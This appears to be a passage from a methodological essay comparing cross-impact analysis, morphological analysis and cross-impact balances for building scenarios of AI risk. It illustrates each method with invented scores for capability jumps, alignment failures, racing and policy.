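Out of 100 futures, 45 have both a jump and a failure, and only 5 have a failure without a law. At least 40 must therefore have a jump, a failure and a law, so the chance of a law given a jump is at least 80%, not 10%. A contradiction like this can easily arise when different specialists fill in different parts of a matrix, even if each specialist is consistent.

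For three events, the sum of their probabilities minus the chance of each pair occurring together can't exceed 100%. Answers can pass this check and still be incoherent. The specialists' answers do, since 150% − 45% − 45% − 5% = 55%. A complete test treats the probability of every scenario as an unknown and uses a computer to look for values that are never negative, add up to 1 and reproduce every answer. Four yes-or-no events have 16 unknowns. If no such values exist, the answers are incoherent.

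Another simple check applies to factors with several possible outcomes. One of the outcomes must occur, so none can become more likely without another becoming less likely. In a study of 3D printing for the Finnish Defence Forces, Roponen and Salo asked experts to rate how each outcome of one factor would affect each outcome of another. The experts broke this rule when they rated stable growth in the printing industry as neutral or favorable for every possible level of printing costs. Roponen and Salo found similar inconsistencies throughout the matrix, many of them less obvious. They also give an invented example about electricity supply, in which seemingly reasonable answers produce joint probabilities that sum to 101.4%.

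### Correcting answers after the experts have given them

Enzer used a simple boundary rule to correct answers outside their limits. Suppose an expert gives 30% for a jump, 10% for a failure and 50% for a failure given a jump. The weighted average then implies a negative probability of a failure without a jump. The computer sets this to zero and recalculates, which reduces the 50% to 33%. The rule makes the smallest change that restores the limits and gives a single answer, but it also commits the expert to the view that failures never happen without a jump. It does not correct contradictions within the limits, such as those in Gordon's table.

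SMIC-74, which Duperrin and Godet published in 1974, adjusts all the answers together. Experts estimate the probability of each event, and its probability if each other event does or does not occur. The program treats the probabilities of the 2ⁿ scenarios as unknowns. Any set of scenario probabilities implies a chance that events i and j both occur, written p(i and j), and a chance that i occurs without j. The program looks for the set that minimizes the total of these squared differences over all pairs:

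[P(i|j) × P(j) − p(i and j)]² + [P(i|not j) × P(not j) − p(i and not j)]²

The scenario probabilities must add up to 1, and none can be negative. The result is coherent by construction.

Suppose that, in the example of the jump and the failure, the experts' answers about non-occurrence fit the weighted average. The least-squares solution then puts the chance of both events at 13.5%, halfway between the contradictory values of 18% and 9%. It also moves the overall chance of a jump from 40% to 44.5%, and that of a failure from 30% to 25.5%. The chance of a failure given a jump falls from 45% to 30%, and the chance of a jump given a failure rises from 30% to 53%. The correction has changed all four answers, including the overall probabilities, which the experts may have been surest about.

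Squared differences also give little weight to rare events. Doubling a joint probability from 0.5% to 1% adds the same amount to the total as changing one from 20% to 20.5%. A correction can therefore distort an expert's estimate of an unlikely disaster to fit common events slightly better.

SMIC also doesn't determine a unique set of scenario probabilities. Mitchell and Tydeman objected that very many sets could fit equally well, because the experts' answers cover only single events and pairs and leave open how likely three or more events are to occur together. In the previous section's three-event example, the answers are coherent, but the chance that all three events occur could be anywhere from 4.5% to 12%.

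SMIC's developers added a rule that selects the solution in which the most probable scenario has the highest possible probability. They reasoned that most experts answer with one clearly favored future in mind. In the running example, the most probable scenario is that none of the three events happens. The rule raises its probability to the maximum of 47%, which lowers the chance of all three events to 4.5%, the lowest value the answers allow. The odds-ratio simulation, which assumes that effects multiply, puts the chance of all three at about 11% from the same answers. In a study of risk, a rule that favors the uneventful future errs toward understating the danger.

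Mitchell and Tydeman proposed a linear calculation meant to yield a unique ranking of scenarios. But using a formula to pick one solution doesn't add information that the experts never gave, so the ranking still depends on the formula.

### Turoff's alternative: leave the answers alone

Turoff assumed that a person could supply a consistent set of estimates. Instead of correcting the experts' answers, he built an interactive program that showed users what their answers implied and let them revise those answers until the model behaved as they expected. In his model, the logarithm of an event's odds is a constant, which represents everything outside the event set, plus the sum of the other events' effects, each weighted by the probability of the event that causes it.

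This reproduces the experts' conditional probabilities exactly but can violate the weighted average. If the probability of a jump is 40%, that of a failure is 30%, and that of a failure given a jump is 45%, the formula puts the probability of a failure without a jump at about 22%. The overall probability of a failure would then be 31%, not the stated 30%. The discrepancy is small here but grows as effects become stronger.

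Each set of answers produces a single scenario, because the program always settles the most certain event next. Schindler sees little reason to treat that scenario as the only one, particularly when surprises are likely. He also doubts that people can produce a consistent set of probabilities for a complex problem on demand. Users who revise their answers until the results look right may just be reproducing what they believed at the start.

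Turoff returned to scenario building decades later in *Scenario construction via Delphi and cross-impact analysis* (Bañuls and Turoff, 2011), which sets out requirements for groups that choose events and estimate cross-impacts together as part of continuous planning.

### Preventing contradictions during questioning

Another approach is to catch each contradiction as it arises. Rakesh Sarin proposed a program that checks every answer against the earlier ones and shows the expert what range remains open for the next. Because the program rejects incoherent answers, it never has to alter one afterwards. However, early answers restrict later ones, so an expert who starts with a poor estimate may have to distort several good ones to fit it, unless the program allows the expert to revise earlier answers.

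Sarin's program could also handle combinations of three or more events. According to Schindler, Sarin argued that earlier answers often restrict these combinations so tightly that there is no need to ask about them. In the running example, though, the earlier answers still allow the chance of a law after both a jump and a failure to be anywhere from 25% to 67%. Unless the expert also estimates that chance, more than one set of scenario probabilities fits the answers.

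Salo and colleagues apply the same idea by asking experts for a symmetric measure of dependence, which is how many times as likely one outcome becomes if another is known to occur. An expert who says that a jump makes a failure 1.5 times as likely has also said that a failure makes a jump 1.5 times as likely, so the two halves of the matrix are always consistent. Experts can give a range instead of a single number. Before each new question, the computer finds the lowest and highest answers that the laws of probability allow, given all the earlier answers.

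Because of this symmetry, the answers describe evidence, not causes. In the running example, a failure is 2.2 times as likely given a law (66% instead of 30%), even if the law prevents accidents. An analyst who used this ratio to estimate the effect of passing a law would conclude that laws cause failures.

Salo and colleagues also don't look for a unique distribution. They calculate the lowest and highest levels of risk among all the distributions that fit the answers. For the three AI events, their approach would give a range of 4.5% to 12% for the chance that all three occur. The width of the range shows how much the experts' answers leave undetermined.

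The main example assesses how likely it is that the radiation dose to people from a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium will exceed a safety threshold. It has nine uncertain factors and 1,152 scenarios. The inputs came from an existing probability model rather than from new questions to experts. The figures are illustrative and do not measure the safety of the real site.

| Information used | Highest possible probability of exceeding the threshold |
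|---|---|
| Probabilities of each factor's outcomes | 57.6% |
| The same, plus cross-impacts between linked factors | 57.1% |
| The same, plus near-independence of six factors | 42.7% |

The cross-impacts between linked factors barely reduced the upper limit. Most of the reduction came from stating that six of the nine factors, those that no other factor in the model influences, were almost independent of one another. In a matrix of AI risks, a blank cell could also matter more than a carefully estimated one, depending on whether it means that two factors are unconnected or that nobody was asked about them. The method also takes a lot of computation, because ratios between probabilities lead to equations that are hard to solve when there are many factors.

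Roponen and Salo accept that experts will contradict themselves, and look for the distribution that best fits their answers. They use the same symmetric ratio and, like SMIC, minimize squared differences between joint probabilities. Unlike SMIC, they keep the probabilities of single outcomes exactly as the experts gave them and change only the links. Their program adds one factor at a time, which makes large problems manageable. In the 3D-printing study, a laptop calculated the 177,147 scenario probabilities in 3.9 seconds, helped by judgements about which factors were unrelated. Larger computers ran out of memory when fitting all the scenarios at once, even with only tens of thousands of them.

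Several distributions may still fit equally well, and the one the program returns depends on the algorithm and its starting point. The researchers chose a starting point that tends to spread probability evenly where the experts have given no information. Factors entered early have more influence on the final probabilities, so the researchers recommend starting with factors that later ones don't affect. That is difficult for AI, where racing and capability gains may reinforce each other.

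Analysts can limit these problems by using the program's output to guide further questions. The output shows which answers differ most from the fitted distribution, so experts can reconsider them. Analysts can also search for other distributions that fit equally well, including the one that gives a particular scenario its highest probability. If that scenario is a disaster, the search shows how likely it could be without contradicting the fitted links.

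## Morphological analysis: which combinations of conditions are possible

In morphological analysis, analysts judge only which conditions of the different factors can exist together, which avoids contradictory probabilities. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed the method from the 1930s onward. Zwicky (1948), in the *Halley lecture*, calls it "nothing more than an orderly way of looking at things". The aim was to survey every possible solution to a large problem, so that people could choose among them rationally instead of working on whichever came to mind first.

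Zwicky's best-known tool is the morphological box, a table with one dimension for each factor. Each cell is a configuration, which combines one condition from every factor. Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, adapts one of Zwicky's own problems, the conversion of energy. The box lists five forms that energy can take at each of three stages: initially, in transmission and in storage. This gives 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, configurations. One of these, kinetic then electrical then chemical energy, describes a hydroelectric plant that charges a battery. The box also contains combinations that an engineer might never have considered, which is why Zwicky wanted people to examine all of them.

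Russell Rhyne adapted the method to social futures, which nobody can choose the way an inventor chooses the best cell in the box. He called his version *field anomaly relaxation* because it removes anomalies, or combinations that cannot exist, from the field. *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures* (Duczynski, 2000) describes Rhyne's four steps. Analysts form a first view of how the future might unfold, list the factors and their conditions, eliminate pairs of conditions that cannot coexist, and arrange the remaining configurations on a tree of possible histories. Ute von Reibnitz independently developed a similar check of pairs in Switzerland. Kilian and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, have since built AI scenarios from factors and conditions.

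### The four AI factors with three conditions each

For this method, each yes-or-no event in the running example becomes a factor with three conditions, each describing the whole period from 2027 to 2031. The conditions and the judgements about them below are invented.

| Factor | First condition | Second condition | Third condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The ability index does not rise | It rises without a jump | It jumps |
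| Alignment | No harmful failure | Only failures below the damage threshold | A serious failure |
| Racing | No leading developer releases a model after cutting a required safety test to keep up with rivals | One does | At least two do |
| Policy | Neither a binding US law nor a worldwide ban | A binding US law, but no worldwide ban | A worldwide ban on training and releasing new models, which everyone obeys throughout |

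Choosing one condition from each row gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, configurations. There are six pairs of factors, and each has nine pairs of conditions, so experts have 54 pairs to judge.

### Cross-consistency assessment

Ritchey calls the check of pairs a *cross-consistency assessment*. An outside facilitator with no stake in the problem leads a group of experts through these steps:

1. The facilitator picks two factors and asks whether they are directly connected. If not, the group leaves all their pairs open.
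2. If they are, the group considers each pair of conditions and asks whether the two can coexist.
3. The group gives the pair a hyphen if it is a good fit, a K if it is possible but unlikely or problematic, and an X if it is impossible.
4. Someone writes down the reason for each judgement that isn't obvious.
5. A computer removes every configuration that contains an X.

The group often has to stop and redefine a factor because people discover they meant different things by it. Ritchey treats this as a benefit and calls the procedure a "garbage detector". If two neighboring conditions receive the same judgement in every pair, the scale is too fine and the group can merge them.

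There are three kinds of reason for an X. The first is a *logical* contradiction, which follows from the definitions alone. For example, if everyone obeys a ban on releasing new models, no developer can release one after cutting a safety test, so the ban is incompatible with the second and third racing conditions.

An *empirical* incompatibility rests on what people know about the world. In a study of disaster planning in Kobe, Japan, Ritchey marked earthquake prevention as impossible because nobody can prevent earthquakes yet. In the AI example, the experts might decide that capabilities cannot jump during the ban because a jump would need a new model.

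A *normative* judgement excludes a pair that the group considers bad practice or unethical. Swedish fire chiefs told Ritchey that giving specialized equipment to almost every rescue service without proper training was possible but bad policy. A group studying AI might similarly object to a future with a serious alignment failure and no binding law.

Each excluded pair appears in nine configurations, because the other two factors can each take any of three conditions. Excluding the pair of a ban and two or more racing developers reduces the 81 configurations to 72, and excluding a ban with one racing developer leaves 63. A ban with a capability jump also appears in nine configurations, but the racing exclusions have already removed six of them, so excluding this pair removes three more and leaves 60.

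Excluding combinations of a serious failure and no law would remove another nine and leave 51. Ritchey wants groups to label normative judgements separately so that ideology is not mistaken for evidence and weak factual arguments do not obscure a real ethical concern. The distinction matters even more in a study of risk. A rescue service can sensibly discard bad options because it chooses its own equipment, but analysts who discard a possible disaster because it ought not to happen remove a future they should be preparing for.

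Asking whether two conditions are directly connected helps keep experts from excluding a pair that their other judgements already rule out. Suppose a fifth factor describes how widely people use AI in critical systems. The experts exclude wide use when capabilities do not rise, and they exclude a serious failure when use is narrow. Together, these judgements rule out a serious failure without a rise in capabilities. Excluding that pair directly as well changes nothing at first. But if the experts later decide that wide use is possible without a rise in capabilities, the direct exclusion will still rule out the serious failures that could follow.

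Once the X marks are in place, analysts can fix any condition and see which configurations remain possible. Fixing the worldwide ban leaves six. None includes racing or a capability jump, but any of the three alignment conditions can still occur.

### Why a few hundred judgements can cover a million configurations

For n factors with k conditions each, there are kⁿ configurations but only k² × n(n − 1)/2 pairs of conditions. Ten factors with four conditions each give 1,048,576 configurations and 720 pairs. Marking a single pair with an X, for inconsistent, removes the 65,536 configurations that contain it.

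Exclusions also accumulate quickly, because a configuration of ten factors contains 45 pairs of conditions, and a single excluded pair rules it out. If experts excluded a tenth of all pairs at random, the expected share of configurations remaining would be 0.9⁴⁵, or just under 1%. With four factors, it would be 0.9⁶, or 53%.

Ritchey reports that the assessment typically removes 90% or even 99% of the configurations in a field. In a simplified model of Sweden's bomb-shelter policy, 45 of 2,304 configurations survived. Duczynski's study of the future environment of Australian special operations forces reduced 14,400 configurations to 403. The calculation above suggests that a large reduction may reflect the number of factors more than how much the experts know about them.

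### Where judging pairs goes wrong

Some combinations are impossible even though every pair of conditions within them is possible. Suppose the world has only enough advanced chips for two giant training runs, and the model has a yes-or-no factor for whether each of three developers completes one. Because any two developers can complete runs, the analyst marks no pair with an X, and all eight configurations remain, including the impossible one in which all three developers succeed.

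After the pairwise filter, Rhyne's method applies a second one, in which analysts judge each surviving configuration as a whole. According to Duczynski, Rhyne found that this removed about half of the remaining configurations. Some of those may have been possible, but checking only pairs still seems to miss a good deal. The second filter is practical only when few enough configurations survive the first for people to read them.

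Merging factors is another remedy. The Swedish bomb-shelter model combined shelter size and crowding into one factor with four conditions. In the chip example, a merged factor could describe the first two developers together. An X between "both complete a run" and "the third developer completes a run" would then remove only the impossible case.

Ritchey's K lets a group keep unlikely pairs, but his definition of an empirical incompatibility includes "highly improbable" relationships as well as impossible ones. Groups that use X for improbable pairs can exclude more than they realize. If they exclude ten pairs that each have a 2% chance of occurring, they could discard futures with a combined probability of up to 20%. A study of rare disasters should therefore reserve X for pairs the group believes cannot occur.

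Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, object that a single doubtful pair of conditions can eliminate an interesting combination. They rate each pair from −3 to +3 and average the ratings, so that good fits can compensate for a bad one. In their invented example of an electricity company, one combination consists of competitors from other industries, few customers leaving and slow digitalization. Its three pairs score −3, −3 and +3, an average of −1, which ranks it low without ruling it out.

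Averaging can also hide a real contradiction. If a configuration of ten factors had one pair rated −3 and 44 pairs rated +1, its average would be 0.91, close to the average of 1 it would have if every pair were rated +1. Seeve and Vilkkumaa's method allows a rating of minus infinity when one pair should be enough to exclude a configuration. Using that rating only for logical contradictions would avoid both problems.

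The most serious error for unprecedented risks is to exclude a pair because none of the experts can imagine it. In the AI example, the experts excluded a capability jump during a worldwide ban because they thought a jump needed a new model. But developers might find a much better way to run the models they already have, perhaps by coordinating thousands of copies. The ability index could then jump while everyone obeyed the ban. The mistaken X removed three configurations, including one in which a serious alignment failure occurs despite the ban. The results would therefore omit a possibility that a government considering a ban would want to know about.

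Experts have few past cases to correct their intuitions about such events. Ritchey advises groups to stay open to combinations that at first seem impossible or "just plain weird", and suggests marking some pairs as wild cards that a new technology could make possible. The written reasons also help, because a later reader can't challenge an X without a stated reason such as "a jump needs a new model". These steps don't cover a condition that nobody listed. Ritchey's software requires users to add an option such as "none of the above" when a condition fits nothing in another factor's list, but someone still has to work out what that option might contain.

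Ritchey also observes that models of the distant future often keep a large share of their configurations, because developments are hard to rule out with confidence. This is a difficulty for AI, because the method saves the most work when experts exclude many pairs, but they have the least basis for exclusions when the risks are new. The three exclusions in the example leave 74% of the configurations, and correcting the mistaken one raises this to 78%.

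Comparing different groups' exclusions would show how much they depend on who makes them. In 1998 Ritchey was planning trials in which different groups would work with the same factors and conditions, then meet to discuss their disagreements.

### What the method leaves out

A serious alignment failure appears in 20 of the 60 surviving configurations, but this does not mean its probability is one in three, because the configurations have no probabilities attached. The share depends on how finely the analysts divided the possibilities. If they split "no harmful failure" into two conditions, the share with a serious failure would fall, even though the actual risk would be the same.

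The method also ignores the direction of influence. A binding law and a serious failure count as compatible whether the law was a response to the failure, did not prevent it or had nothing to do with it. Cross-impact balances add this information through influence scores.

Morphological analysis also leaves out order in time, although the last step of Rhyne's method adds some of it. Duczynski's group wrote configurations on sticky notes and moved them around a wall until everyone agreed on a plausible tree of histories, which showed sequences of events but no dates. One branch led to a future with a worse environment and a weaker economy, and Duczynski suggested continued forest burning in Malaysia and Indonesia as a possible cause.

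Defenders reply that the method is meant to structure a problem, not to forecast. Ritchey argues that social and political problems contain factors nobody can measure and uncertainties nobody can remove, which makes causal models and simulations "relatively useless" for them. Seeve and Vilkkumaa distinguish what can happen from what is most likely to happen, and add that estimating probabilities too early can pull a group back toward business as usual.

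This is a good reason to leave the surviving configurations unranked, but it does not justify the exclusions, since each X is itself a forecast that a combination will not happen. It also does little to help someone with a limited budget decide which of 60 possible futures to prepare for first.

### Choosing a few scenarios

People struggle to compare more than a handful of detailed scenarios, so analysts have to choose a few of the combinations that remain. A common shortcut is to skip the survey of combinations and build four scenarios from the extremes of the two most important factors. This is easy but can leave out much of what the other factors might do.

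Duczynski grouped similar configurations instead. Two configurations could share a group if they differed by one step on at most three of the seven factors. This reduced 403 configurations to 46 groups, from which the study developed 20 scenarios. Duczynski acknowledged that the grouping risked diluting the results.

Other methods use a computer to find scenarios that differ as much as possible. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* proposes this to avoid sets in which every scenario stays close to business as usual and sets that mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. Seeve and Vilkkumaa point out that choosing the most distant scenarios can leave some conditions out, so they look for the smallest set that includes every condition at least once. Among sets of that size, they prefer the one whose weakest scenario has the highest average rating. In the electricity example, they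 choose four scenarios that each score 2.33 over a set with a higher average score but a minimum of 2.

Three scenarios are enough to include every condition in the AI example:

| Scenario | Capability | Alignment | Racing | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No rise | No harmful failure | None | Worldwide ban |
| B | Rise without a jump | Minor failures | One developer | US law |
| C | Jump | Serious failure | Two or more developers | No law or ban |

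The three scenarios include all twelve conditions, but they are still misleading because they group good conditions together and bad ones together. A reader might conclude that a law prevents serious failures. The scenarios contain only 18 of the 51 pairs that the experts allowed. Showing every allowed pair would take at least nine scenarios, because capability and alignment alone form nine pairs. However, Carlsen and Talebian, who found that six major sets of global scenarios were fairly diverse, raise the concern that adding scenarios to cover more possibilities can also add redundant ones.

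*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses optimization to look for sets of scenarios that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. Analysts who have a policy in mind can also select scenarios that expose its weaknesses. Carlsen and coauthors combined this criterion with diversity in a study of climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins. For a proposed AI law, the same approach would favor scenarios in which the law is in force and a serious failure still happens, a combination missing from the set of three above.

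## Cross-impact balances: which combinations sustain themselves

Some of the 60 configurations that passed the morphological filter could last for years, while others would soon change into different ones. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Weimer-Jehle described in full in 2006, is a way to find the ones that could last. It needs only addition and comparison, whereas critics had complained that earlier cross-impact methods built complex calculations on rough expert judgements.

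Experts score only the direct influence of each state on the states of other factors, usually from −3 to +3, with 0 for no influence. To test a scenario, an analyst takes the rows of the matrix for the states it contains and adds up each column, which gives every state a total. In symbols, a scenario is self-consistent if, for every factor j and every alternative state l:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

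Here zᵢ is the state of factor i in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the score for the influence of state k of factor i on state l of factor j. The left side is the total for the state in the scenario, and the right side is the total for a rival state.

Weimer-Jehle illustrates the rule with five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or stay indifferent. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are self-consistent. Two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion in both combinations, although neither influences the other directly. The calculation thus reveals indirect links even though the experts score only direct ones.

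### Scores for the four AI factors

Each factor in the running example now has two states. These describe current conditions rather than whether something happened between 2027 and 2031, so a law can lapse and a jump can end. The scores are invented and replace the few used earlier to introduce self-consistency.

| Current state | Effect on a capability jump | Effect on a serious failure | Effect on intense racing | Effect on binding policy |
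|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | – | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Steady capability | – | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Serious failure | −1 | – | −1 | +3 |
| Minor failures | +1 | – | +1 | −2 |
| Intense racing | +2 | +2 | – | −2 |
| Restrained racing | −1 | −1 | – | +1 |
| Binding policy | −2 | −2 | −3 | – |
| Weak policy | +1 | +1 | +2 | – |

The opposite state gets the same score with the sign reversed, so a jump scores −2 on restrained racing. Weimer-Jehle recommends scores that add up to zero because whatever promotes one state holds back its rivals. A positive total favors the state named at the top of the column, a negative total favors its opposite, and zero is a tie.

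A calm scenario might combine steady capability, minor failures, restrained racing and weak policy. A jump in capability scores +1 from minor failures, −1 from restrained racing and +1 from weak policy, for a total of +1. The scores favor a jump over steady capability, so the scenario is not self-consistent.

The other 15 scenarios fail too:

| Capability | Failures | Racing | Policy | Totals for jump, serious failure, racing, binding policy | Factors in the wrong state |
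|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Minor | Restrained | Weak | +1, −1, +2, −2 | Capability, racing |
| Steady | Minor | Restrained | Binding | −2, −4, −3, −2 | Policy |
| Steady | Minor | Intense | Weak | +4, +2, +2, −5 | Capability, failures |
| Steady | Minor | Intense | Binding | +1, −1, −3, −5 | Capability, racing, policy |
| Steady | Serious | Restrained | Weak | −1, −1, 0, +3 | Failures, policy |
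| Steady | Serious | Restrained | Binding | −4, −4, −5, +3 | Failures |
| Steady | Serious | Intense | Weak | +2, +2, 0, 0 | Capability |
| Steady | Serious | Intense | Binding | −1, −1, −5, 0 | Failures, racing |
| Jump | Minor | Restrained | Weak | +1, +2, +5, 0 | Failures, racing |
| Jump | Minor | Restrained | Binding | −2, −1, 0, 0 | Capability |
| Jump | Minor | Intense | Weak | +4, +5, +5, −3 | Failures |
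| Jump | Minor | Intense | Binding | +1, +2, 0, −3 | Failures, policy |
| Jump | Serious | Restrained | Weak | −1, +2, +3, +5 | Capability, racing, policy |
| Jump | Serious | Restrained | Binding | −4, −1, −2, +5 | Capability, failures |
| Jump | Serious | Intense | Weak | +2, +5, +3, +2 | Policy |
| Jump | Serious | Intense | Binding | −1, +2, −2, +2 | Capability, racing |

### Succession: following the scores until they settle or repeat

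An analyst can use the same totals to ask what a scenario would turn into. The procedure, called succession, moves every factor that is in the wrong state to the state with the highest total, then recalculates the totals and repeats. Because the number of scenarios is finite, the sequence must eventually reach a self-consistent scenario or start repeating itself. From the calm starting point, it repeats:

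| Step | Capability | Failures | Racing | Policy | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady | Minor | Restrained | Weak | Starting point |
| 2 | Jump | Minor | Intense | Weak | Capability jumps and racing begins |
| 3 | Jump | Serious | Intense | Weak | A serious failure occurs |
| 4 | Jump | Serious | Intense | Binding | A law takes effect |
| 5 | Steady | Serious | Restrained | Binding | Capability growth slows and racing eases |
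| 6 | Steady | Minor | Restrained | Binding | Serious failures stop |
| 1 | Steady | Minor | Restrained | Weak | The law lapses |

The ten scenarios outside this cycle all lead into it, if a tied factor keeps its current state.

The cycle comes from a feedback loop in which failures bring about a law, the law suppresses failures, and support for the law then fades. Ordinary conditional probabilities can't express the first two links together, because if failures make a law more probable, a law must also make failures more probable. Influence scores can express both because they describe what one factor causes in another, rather than what it is evidence for.

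Weimer-Jehle proves that a matrix always has at least one self-consistent scenario if it is symmetric, meaning that any two states influence each other equally. In a symmetric matrix, updating one factor at a time can never produce a cycle, because every update raises the sum of the influences within the scenario. The AI matrix is asymmetric, since a serious failure has an effect of +3 on binding policy, while binding policy has an effect of −2 on a serious failure.

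### How one judgement changes the answer

Suppose the experts raise the effect of restrained racing on binding policy from +1 to +3, perhaps because companies that have stopped racing no longer lobby against the law. The only self-consistent scenario is now the one with steady capability, minor failures, restrained racing and binding policy. Its total for binding policy is −1 − 2 + 3, or zero, which only ties with the best alternative. Weimer-Jehle calls such scenarios *marginally* consistent.

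A different two-point change has the opposite result. If the experts leave the effect of restraint at +1 but lower the effect of a serious failure on binding policy from +3 to +1, the only self-consistent scenario combines a jump, a serious failure, intense racing and weak policy. In that scenario, the failure doesn't create enough pressure for binding policy to overcome the resistance that comes with racing.

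Changing any single score in the original matrix by one point would not create a self-consistent scenario. Eleven different two-point changes to a single score would, producing four different scenarios between them. Experts could easily disagree by two points about how a legislature would react to an event that has never happened.

In the version with the stronger effect of restraint, all 16 scenarios lead to the calm one with a law, if tied factors keep their current states. This does not make that outcome certain, or even likely. An outcome's *weight* is the number of scenarios that lead to it. Every starting point counts equally, whether or not it resembles the present, and the total depends on how finely the experts divided each factor into states.

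The path to the stable scenario matters too, because a report that listed only the self-consistent scenario would show a safe future and omit the serious failure that can precede it. From the calm starting point, the sequence passes through racing and a serious failure before it settles. Six of the eight scenarios that start without a serious failure later pass through one. If each step took two years, a five-year forecast would end after the failure but before the law.

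### What the updating rule contributes

Succession needs a rule for which factors change at each step. Weimer-Jehle describes four:

- Every factor in the wrong state moves to its best state at once. This is the usual rule, and the one behind the six-step cycle.
- Every such factor moves, but only to a neighboring state. With two states per factor, this is the same as the usual rule.
- Only the factor under the most pressure moves, meaning the one with the largest gap between its current total and its best alternative.
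- Only the first factor in the wrong state moves, with the factors listed from fastest to slowest.

The rule can change the cycles and the weights, but not which scenarios are self-consistent. If only the factor under the most pressure changes at each step, the AI example goes through eight scenarios instead of six, and racing starts before the capability jump instead of at the same time. If the analyst assumes that capability changes fastest, followed by failures, racing and policy, the cycle has just four scenarios. Capability jumps, a serious failure follows, capability slows and the failures stop. Racing never intensifies and no law takes effect, because capability and failures keep changing before the slower factors can.

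All of these sequences come from the same scores, but a policymaker who saw only the six-step cycle might conclude that a law will follow a disaster, while one who saw only the four-step cycle might conclude that none will. The experts never said how quickly each factor responds, so the analyst supplied that information by choosing a rule.

*Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld, 2026) criticizes the usual rule for giving every factor the same response time, which makes the order in which factors appear to change a product of the procedure. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) describes succession over several periods as "structured expert judgement stepped through time". Ross considers it useful for exploration and stress tests, but warns against treating the results as forecasts from a model checked against data.

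### Whether the scores can be added

The scores have no unit. An expert who scores one influence +3 and another +1 means that the first is stronger, but not necessarily three times as strong. The method nevertheless adds the scores as if they were measurements. Ross and colleagues accept this criticism and describe the resulting scenarios as fixed points of one panel's judgement, not as equilibria estimated from data.

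Multiplying all the scores for influences on one factor by the same positive number doesn't change the results, but stretching the scale unevenly can. In the AI example with the stronger effect of restraint, the law survives only if one strong influence (3) can offset a weak one (1) and a moderate one (2) together. If the experts think of a strong influence as worth only 2.5, the scenario is no longer stable, and if they think of it as worth 4, it is stable by a wider margin. A facilitator could ask them directly whether restraint would outweigh the other two influences.

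The original result is more robust. No values for weak, moderate and strong influences make any of the 16 scenarios self-consistent, as long as the values increase in that order. Analysts can run this check whenever they doubt that the steps on the scale are equal.

Adding scores also assumes that the influence of one state does not depend on the others. Weimer-Jehle replies that sums can still represent some dependence of this kind. For example, if a law will pass only after both a jump and a serious failure, experts can score each as +1 when present and −2 when absent. Either one alone gives a total of −1, so the law does not pass, while both together give +2, so it does.

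Sums can't represent every combination, though. Suppose legislators would pass a law after a failure alone or a jump alone, but not if neither happened. If both happened, they would be too afraid of falling behind other countries to pass one. Whatever scores the experts choose, the totals for the two situations with a law must add up to the same number as the totals for the two without one. The first two totals therefore can't both be positive while the other two are both negative.

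Weimer-Jehle proves that every system with a finite number of states can be represented by a balance matrix, though the matrix may need extra factors. In this case, the experts could merge capability and failures into one factor with four states and score the effect of each combination on policy. The proof doesn't guarantee that they will find the correct matrix, because they would first have to notice that capability and failures interact in their influence on policy.

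### Transitions, near misses and uncertain scores

The self-consistency rule discards scenarios that would not last, but a short-lived scenario can do permanent harm. The rule is therefore a poor filter for risk analysis if the dangerous period is a transition. Salo and colleagues object to non-probabilistic cross-impact methods for a closely related reason. Risk assessors usually want estimates that may overstate a risk but will not understate it, and these methods can't guarantee that.

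One remedy is to keep scenarios that fail the test by only a small margin. The margin is the most by which a rival state's total exceeds the total for a state in the scenario. In the original AI matrix, allowing a margin of three points admits no scenarios, but allowing four admits six of the 16. They include the calm starting point, the calm scenario with a law, and the one with a jump, a serious failure, intense racing and weak policy. This restores the dangerous transition, but it leaves the analyst with very different futures and no way to rank them.

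Another remedy is to repeatedly make small random changes to all the scores and record how often each scenario remains self-consistent. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, which obtained its scores from a language model, measures robustness this way. In the AI example with the stronger effect of restraint, these changes would break the tie against the law about half the time, so the scenario's robustness would be only about 50%, even though all 16 starting points lead to it when the scores are unchanged.

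The analyst also has to judge how large the random changes should be. Experts can state how confident they are in each score, so that the analyst can vary doubtful scores more than well-supported ones. Random changes to individual scores won't reveal an error that the whole panel shares, such as a tendency to overestimate how quickly governments act.

Ross extends the tests to sequences spanning several periods. Analysts can apply a single large shock, compare alternative sets of scores, or draw the scores from a range that widens over time. Runs with only ordinary random disturbances provide a baseline. At each step, the program records how far the current scenario is from being self-consistent, so analysts can see transitions. The share of runs that end in a particular scenario is still not that scenario's probability, because the analyst chose the shocks and ranges.

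Ross and colleagues start from one self-consistent scenario, apply a small, sustained push to one factor and calculate how the effects spread through direct and indirect links, without using succession. This can reveal a factor with little direct influence but a large overall effect, or an intervention that seems to work at first but whose effect later reverses. They apply the method to a matrix of 15 factors in the energy transition. It could not be used on the original AI matrix, which has no self-consistent scenario to start from.

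### The Cascade Institute's model of linked global crises

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research center, uses the method in its Polycrisis Core Model to study how crises in different global systems might reinforce one another, and which combinations of conditions could persist around 2040. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.5, which has 11 factors. Five are social, such as the type of government and the level of conflict, and six are material, such as energy, food and climate. The closest factor to AI is information technology, whose states are limited, managed and unmanaged rollout.

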